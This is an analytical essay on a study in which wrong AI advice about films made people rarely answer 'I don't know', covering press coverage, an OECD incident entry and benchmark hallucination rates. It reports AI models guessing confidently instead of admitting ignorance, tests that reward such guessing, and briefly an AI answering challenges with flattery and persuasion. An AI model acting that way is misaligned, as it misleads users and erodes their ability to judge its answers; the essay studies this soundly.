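ANSA, DoNews and ProPakistani all report that payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 3% to 8%. That comparison isn't in the paper, so the three outlets probably took it from the same early articles or from something the researchers sent to the press.

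The accuracy figure for people without AI is a weaker clue to each outlet's source. The paper gives 27.5%, and PCWPlus repeats it exactly. The other five give 27%, although most people would round 27.5% up to 28%. RedUSERS links to the preprint but also gives 27%, so the table lists a news report among its probable sources.

Six articles that agree on a number may therefore reflect only one or two readings of the paper. Reported sample sizes can also mislead. *Intelligenza artificiale, sparisce il "non lo so"* (Dosi, 2026), published by the Italian site TecnoAndroid on 26 July, presents the fall from 44% to 3% as a finding from research on 3,100 people, but it comes from Study 1b, which had 310 participants.

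### Later coverage and AI-written summaries

Romania's HotNews ran the story in its opinion section on 29 July. *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm* (Dumitrescu, 2026) claims in its headline that chatbots "no longer let us" say "I don't know". Participants were always free to say it, and the result is interesting because they rarely did.

HuffPost Greece covered the subject on 13 September. Orfanidou (2026), in *Πόσο δύσκολο είναι να πούμε απλά «δεν ξέρω» στην εποχή της AI*, asks how hard it is to say "I don't know" in the age of AI and discusses several recent studies together. An automatic summary above the article blends their findings, for example in the claim that relying on AI seems to shift people's effort from solving problems to checking the result. The film researchers didn't measure effort, so that claim must come from other work.

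The site warns that its summary was written by an AI and may contain mistakes or omissions. DoNews has a similar notice for its whole item, which an AI model generated. The item gets the percentages right, but it says the researchers used "models such as" Step 3.5 Flash, when that was the only model that advised participants. It also says that the AI often made mistakes but doesn't explain that the researchers had arranged this. A reader who knew only this item would be in roughly the same position as the film participants, with little chance of noticing either problem.

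### How the OECD monitor makes an entry

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also relies on language models. The OECD built it to give governments current evidence about harm from AI and to help develop a common system for reporting such harm. The monitor draws on news reports, and when the OECD announced the first version, it described a media-tracking platform that scanned 150,000 news sources worldwide.

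The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024. The monitor retrieves news events with tags such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car" from a service called Event Registry. Language models then classify the events.

In the entry on the film study, both the summary and the explanation of the label are marked "AI generated". According to the explanation, participants relied on the AI too much, which reduced their critical thinking and resulted in "direct harm to human cognitive health". The OECD also asks people not to report the monitor's contents as its official view or that of its member countries. It is therefore more accurate to write that a language model labelled the study an incident on an OECD website, and wrong to write that the OECD has declared it one.

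Some of the other labels fit poorly. The entry gives the industry as "education and training" and the people affected as "consumers", but the participants were adults paid thirty pence to answer questions about films. The education label may come from Capraro's remarks about children, which many news reports repeated. The entry is dated 19 July, when the first articles appeared and the experiments were already over.

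### What counts as an incident or a hazard

The monitor's two main categories come from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of critical infrastructure
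- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet. The abstract of the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* describes this as the difference between actual harms and potential dangers. When a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, the event is an incident if the patient takes that dose and falls ill, and a hazard if a pharmacist notices the mistake in time.

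According to a summary on the research blog beSpacific, the OECD paper's definitions count psychological harm as a type of harm. The paper also says that the seriousness of an incident depends on context, but leaves how to assess it for later. Countries can decide for themselves which incidents and hazards to cover.

### Does the film study meet the definition?

An AI system was involved, though less directly than the entry implies. All the percentages in the entry come from experiments that used stored replies, so no AI was running when those participants read the advice. Still, the definition includes indirect effects, and a stored reply can mislead someone as easily as a new one.

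Random assignment created a comparison group, so the evidence that the AI's advice caused the results is excellent. When someone follows a chatbot's suggestion outside a study and then becomes ill, nobody can find out what would have happened without the chatbot. The definition covers the use of an AI system and doesn't require fault, so it doesn't matter that the researchers wanted the advice to be wrong.

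Harm is the difficult part. The best argument for the label is that the definition sets no minimum level of harm and includes psychological harm, which needn't be permanent. Participants who had AI in Study 2 were badly overconfident about their answers. A drug that made people this overconfident for ten minutes would have harmed them, even if it wore off before they got home.

But the drug comparison is weaker than it looks. Participants in Study 4 saw the same advice but got twice as many questions right when they were offered ten cents a question, and a payment like that presumably wouldn't reduce a drug's effect much. A false belief about the colour of a turtle also isn't a health problem. The researchers didn't measure participants' health or distress, or follow them up, so "harm to cognitive health" is an interpretation generated by the language model, not a result of the study.

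The label would also be hard to apply consistently. If believing a chatbot's mistake about a film is an injury to health, then so is believing its mistake about a football score or a train time. Such incidents must happen a huge number of times a day, and governments would learn very little about where AI is hurting people from a database that included them.

The OECD entry lists only psychological harm, but the one measurable loss in the study was financial. Under the payment rule, people with AI and stakes ended up with about 33 cents less on average than people with stakes and no AI. About 600 people across Studies 2 to 4 had both AI and stakes, so the total loss was about $200.

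### Consent and engineered questions

An experiment can be an incident even if people agreed to take part. Consent affects whether anyone did something wrong, but the OECD's definition is about whether someone came to harm. A volunteer who suffers liver damage in a drug trial, for example, has still been harmed. The participants in this study signed up for paid research and could decline any question, although the paper contains no statement about ethics approval or informed consent.

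The engineered questions are a better reason to doubt that the study belongs in the incident record. A monitor is supposed to record what AI systems do to people in ordinary life, but researchers created this situation, using film questions on which a mistake could do little harm. Listing it beside cases in which people were harmed treats a safety test as an accident.

"Hazard" is closer, but the experiment itself could hardly have led to an injury, since it asked about film details such as Agatha's hairstyle. The hazard is the wider situation that the experiment imitates, in which people read fluent AI answers about drug doses or chest pain and stop considering that they might not know. This could plausibly lead to injuries. The study provides some evidence for the danger, though only from film questions and an AI that was nearly always wrong. The most accurate entry would therefore describe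 the everyday use of unreliable AI answers as the hazard and cite the experiment as evidence.

A single bad label hardly matters in a large database, but this kind of error could easily recur. The monitor starts from news articles, and articles about experiments often describe the results as something AI is doing to people now, as ProPakistani's headline does. A model that classifies such articles may fail to distinguish a laboratory finding from an event.

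The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the monitor's data, which are media reports, to track how attention moves between 14 themes, according to its abstract. That is a reasonable use, because the film study did attract attention. The number of entries is weaker evidence of whether AI is causing more psychological harm. If another team repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect, the news coverage could add a second incident to the total.

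## Do chatbots rarely say they do not know?

Much of the coverage explained the study by saying that chatbots always have an answer and sound sure of it, so people stop doubting. The Next Web ended its article by suggesting that people are learning from AI products never to say "I don't know". In Tom's Guide, Caswell wrote that ChatGPT "never sounds unsure or even admits it does not know something". The idea was common before the study appeared. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warned of wrong answers in "polished, hyper-confident language", though it gave no measurements to support the "more confidently" in its headline.

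The blogger at Birchtree took a milder view, writing that AI models are more likely than before to say they do not know, but still make mistakes that people need to check for.

The popular explanation is that chatbots rarely say they do not know, and that their certainty stops people from saying "I don't know". The second claim could be false even if the first is true, for example if people would copy any answer on the screen, however tentative.

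### What leading chatbots answered about the films

The AI in the experiments never abstained in its 18 stored replies, but few people use that model. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three better-known chatbots. The table shows the chatbots' answers, marked against the researchers' list of accepted answers.

| Question | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on the ship's bow | Sea monster or dragon (right) | Dragon (right) | Varies between albums (wrong) |
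| Agatha's hairstyle | Milkmaid braids (right) | Crown braid (right) | Milkmaid braids (right) |
| Team uniform | Red with white (right) | Red and white (right) | White and red (right) |
| Monica's vehicle | A scooter (wrong) | No car of her own (wrong) | Toyota Auris (wrong) |
| Turtle's colour | Green (right) | Green, with a patterned shell (right) | Purple shell, pale skin (wrong) |
| Asenath's pet | Cat (right) | Cat (right) | Cat (right) |
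| Total | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

None of the 18 replies was "I don't know". Thirteen were right and had no need to be, so only the five wrong ones test the claim. ChatGPT gave Monica a scooter and added that she later uses it to deliver pizzas. Gemini wrote that she relies on buses and lifts. Claude cited an online database of cars in films for its Toyota Auris, which was close, since the car is a Toyota Aygo. (A participant who copied only "a Toyota" from that reply would have scored.)

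Claude's reply about the ship came closest to an admission of not knowing. It offered to look up the figurehead in a particular album or film. If the design does vary, that is arguably a better answer than the accepted ones, which include a griffin and a bird.

So the coverage was right about how these chatbots behaved when they were wrong, at least on this test. But there were only five wrong answers, and the researchers picked the questions because they tend to make models fail, so the results can't show how often chatbots guess in general.

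### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this on a much larger scale. Its benchmark has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects that include law, health, business and software. The firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives as

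wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The formula leaves out right answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The rate is therefore the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

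Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Three weeks earlier, in October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The next table converts the October rates into answers per hundred questions.

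| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The figure of 65 for Claude is inferred from its net score of 48, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If *a* is the percentage right, then *a* − 0.5 × (100 − *a*) = 48, so *a* is about 65. The same method reproduces the published net scores of both Gemini models to within a point.

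These models differ far more in how often they guess than in how many questions they can answer correctly. Claude got more questions right than either Gemini model, but gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon and about eight times as many as Argon. Among answers that were plainly right or wrong, about 96% of Argon's were right, compared with about 79% of Claude's. Claude might be more useful to someone who can check every answer, but a person who can't check might reasonably prefer Argon.

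"Never admits it does not know" is therefore wrong as a description of AI models in late 2026. Even GPT-6.2 Astra avoided a wrong answer on about four in ten of the questions it couldn't get right. But Caswell was writing about ChatGPT in July, and her description was close to true of OpenAI's models then. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer, rather than declining or being partly right, on 92% of the questions it didn't get right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, lowered that rate to 51% in September and got 4 percentage points more of the questions right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on that version as 63%, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 38 to 19 per hundred questions, while declined or partly right answers rose from about 3 to 18.

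That strongly supports Birchtree's view, though it came two months after the blog post and the trend has not been steady. GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the current version of the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse two months later, at 59%. Google's rate also rose by 7 points from Argon to Carbon, while accuracy rose by 10. Google had released both Gemini models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, so most people were not yet using the models that were best at admitting ignorance.

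The rate also doesn't measure tone. The formula counts a wrong answer that begins "I'm not certain, but" the same as any other wrong answer, so a model that hedged every guess could get the same score as one that sounded sure. A Harvard study described by Axios suggests that tone can be a problem of its own. When consultants challenged output they believed was wrong, the AI responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion instead of a correction.

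### Why a model would guess

Marcoccia and colleagues write that a language model "must always produce an output" and so doesn't suspend judgment as people can. A model does have to produce an output, but that output can be "I don't know", and Argon gave a similar answer to up to half of the questions. How often a model does so depends heavily on its training.

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average however small *p* is, and a developer who tunes a model to score well will end up with one that guesses.

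Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes two simple programs given 10,000 questions about people's birthdays. Both knew 3,000 of the answers. One declined to answer the rest and scored 3,000. The other guessed random dates for the rest and scored 3,023, but gave 6,977 wrong answers. Naru News reports that nine of ten widely used AI tests in the researchers' table give no credit for "I don't know".

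Real models show the same trade-off. In a 2025 comparison that Naru News also describes, OpenAI asked two of its models short factual questions without web search.

| Per hundred questions | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more cautious model | 52 | 22 | 26 |
| The model that nearly always answered | 1 | 24 | 75 |

Ranking the models only by right answers would put the second one ahead, although it was wrong nearly three times as often as the first. By Artificial Analysis' formula, the first model's rate would be about 33% and the second's about 99%.

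A test can remove the incentive by deducting points for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing earns

*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). When *k* is 1, as in the film study's payment rule, the threshold is one half. When *k* is 3, it is three in four.

Some tests already do something like this. Artificial Analysis ranks models on an overall index in which accuracy on its factual questions counts for 10% and avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5%. A model that switched from declining every question it didn't know to guessing at all of them would lose the whole 5%, and its accuracy would have to rise by 50 percentage points to make up for that. But the weight is small enough that a model can guess often and still rank highly. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the index in November with a wrong-guess rate of 59%. Cutting that to Carbon's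 11% would have added only about 2.4 points, though just one point separated Carbon from Claude Opus 5.5.

The argument about tests is a better explanation of why models still guess than of why they differ, since developers who compete on much the same tests have models with rates from 4% to 59%. Developers' priorities must matter too. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who also co-founded an AI company, told Axios that developers optimise for qualities such as speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth.

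Research on what happens inside a model suggests another cause. Naru News reported that in 2025 Anthropic found a circuit in one of its models for declining to answer. The circuit was on by default, and a familiar name switched it off. This worked well for a famous basketball player the model knew a lot about, but it could misfire when the model recognized a name without knowing the particular fact requested. When asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, the model named a famous paper that he hadn't written.

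The film questions fit that description well. *The Grand Budapest Hotel* is a familiar name to any model trained on internet text, but the researchers picked details too minor for people to have written much about. Nobody has shown that Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the experiments, has a similar circuit, so this is only a plausible reason why it never declined.

### Is it the confident tone that affects people?

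The July study had no condition in which the AI hedged or declined to answer, so the effect could have come from any feature of the replies, or simply from getting a reply.

Marcoccia and colleagues leave three mechanisms open, and the confident tone plays a different part in each.

People may trust the AI. Colombatto and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people relied more on AI they thought was accurate, especially on subjects they knew little about. Most people asked about Asenath's pet would know little about the subject. A confident tone could add to this trust, but so could months of getting good answers from another chatbot. The average confidence of 76 out of 100 in Study 2 fits this explanation best, since people who doubted the AI would presumably have given lower ratings.

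Answering may also feel less risky when the AI has supplied an answer. People can copy "Fiat 500" from the screen and blame the AI if it is wrong, instead of inventing an answer or admitting they have none. If so, the AI's tone would hardly matter, because a tentative answer is as easy to copy as a confident one. The high confidence ratings suggest this isn't the whole explanation, unless people were rating the AI's answer more than their own belief in it.

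Finally, a fluent reply may make readers less likely to doubt it. One of the stored replies included the details that Monica's Fiat was a 2007 model and reflected her "practical and resourceful nature". Such details can make a false answer seem like knowledge even without an explicit claim of certainty. Caswell wrote of her own use of ChatGPT that even when it includes phrases like "I believe", the overall response is "truly convincing". If her reaction is typical, teaching chatbots to add such phrases would help less than the coverage implies.

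The experiment with the health chatbot Aida supports the idea that presentation matters, but it tested a chatty style, which is different from sounding certain. A chatbot can express doubt in a friendly, chatty way.

Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that people learn from birth to read doubt in others from cues such as a furrowed brow or a slow answer, and that chatbots give few such cues. If he is right, people may take the absence of these cues as confidence, even when the wording is neutral. For example, "The turtle is grey" expresses no certainty, but a friend who was guessing would probably hesitate before saying it.

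### Plain, hedged and abstaining advice

A direct test would keep the film questions and the wrong answers but vary how the AI expresses them. One group would read "The turtle is grey," a second "I'm not sure, but the turtle may be grey," and a third "I don't know what colour the turtle is." A fourth would have no AI. Everyone could decline to answer and would rate their confidence.

The hedged group would be the most informative, because each mechanism predicts a different result for it.

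| If the main cause is | "I don't know" with hedged advice | Confidence with hedged advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | More common than with plain advice | Lower |
| A lower cost of committing | Still rare, because there is something to type | Lower |
| Fluency that cuts doubt short | Still rare | Still high |

The coverage's explanation can be right only if the result matches the first row. In the second row, hedging would make people less sure of their answers but wouldn't stop them from answering. Telling the last two rows apart requires the confidence ratings, because a tentative answer still counts as an answer. The results would probably be less tidy than the table, because several mechanisms may work at once.

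All three mechanisms predict that if the chatbot said it didn't know, people would say "I don't know" about as often as they do without AI. If they still rarely said it, the cause would have to be something about having an AI tool other than the tone or content of its advice. They might also say it more often than without AI, if they reason that a question the chatbot can't answer must be very hard.

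Such an experiment would be feasible. In Study 3, the researchers clearly detected a six-point rise in "I don't know" answers with just over 200 people in each group. Four groups of that size would total about 850 people, as many as took part in Study 4.

A second experiment would have to mix right and wrong advice, because blanket hedging has a cost that the film questions hide. Suppose that an AI is right on 50 questions in a hundred, and that people follow 90% of its plain answers and 50% of its hedged ones. (These numbers are invented.)

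| What the AI hedges | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 45 |
| Everything | 25 | 25 |
| A random half of its answers | 35 | 35 |
| Only its wrong answers | 45 | 25 |

Only the last kind of hedging helps people tell good advice from bad, while the other kinds make people follow less of both. Whether chatbots can hedge in the right places is a separate problem from whether people pay attention when they do.

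Older chatbots were poor at judging their own performance. In the research that Oppenheimer worked on, published in 2025, people and chatbots both overestimated how well they would do at various tasks, but only people lowered their estimates afterwards. In a drawing-recognition game with 20 sketches, Gemini predicted about 10 correct answers, got fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14. Doubt from a chatbot like that would have been of little use, but Trent Cash, who led the research, still suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is, because low confidence is a good reason not to rely on its answer.

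The Gemini 4 models' results on factual questions suggest that some newer models can choose fairly well when to decline. But Argon's few wrong answers could create a different problem, because a person who has often seen a chatbot say "I don't know" has good reason to believe it when it does answer, and may stop checking. Axios raises the same worry about accuracy in general. Researchers could test this by having people use a model that abstains often, then inserting a confident mistake and seeing whether they catch it less often than people used to a model that guesses.

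The blogger at Birchtree proposes another comparison to show how much of this is specific to AI. People would read inaccurate blog posts written by humans, and researchers would count how many believed them. For the film questions, researchers could show everyone "The turtle is grey" but tell half of them that it came from a chatbot and half that it came from a fan's website. If "I don't know" became equally rare in both groups, the cause would be how people treat any ready answer, and AI would matter mainly because it supplies so many of them.
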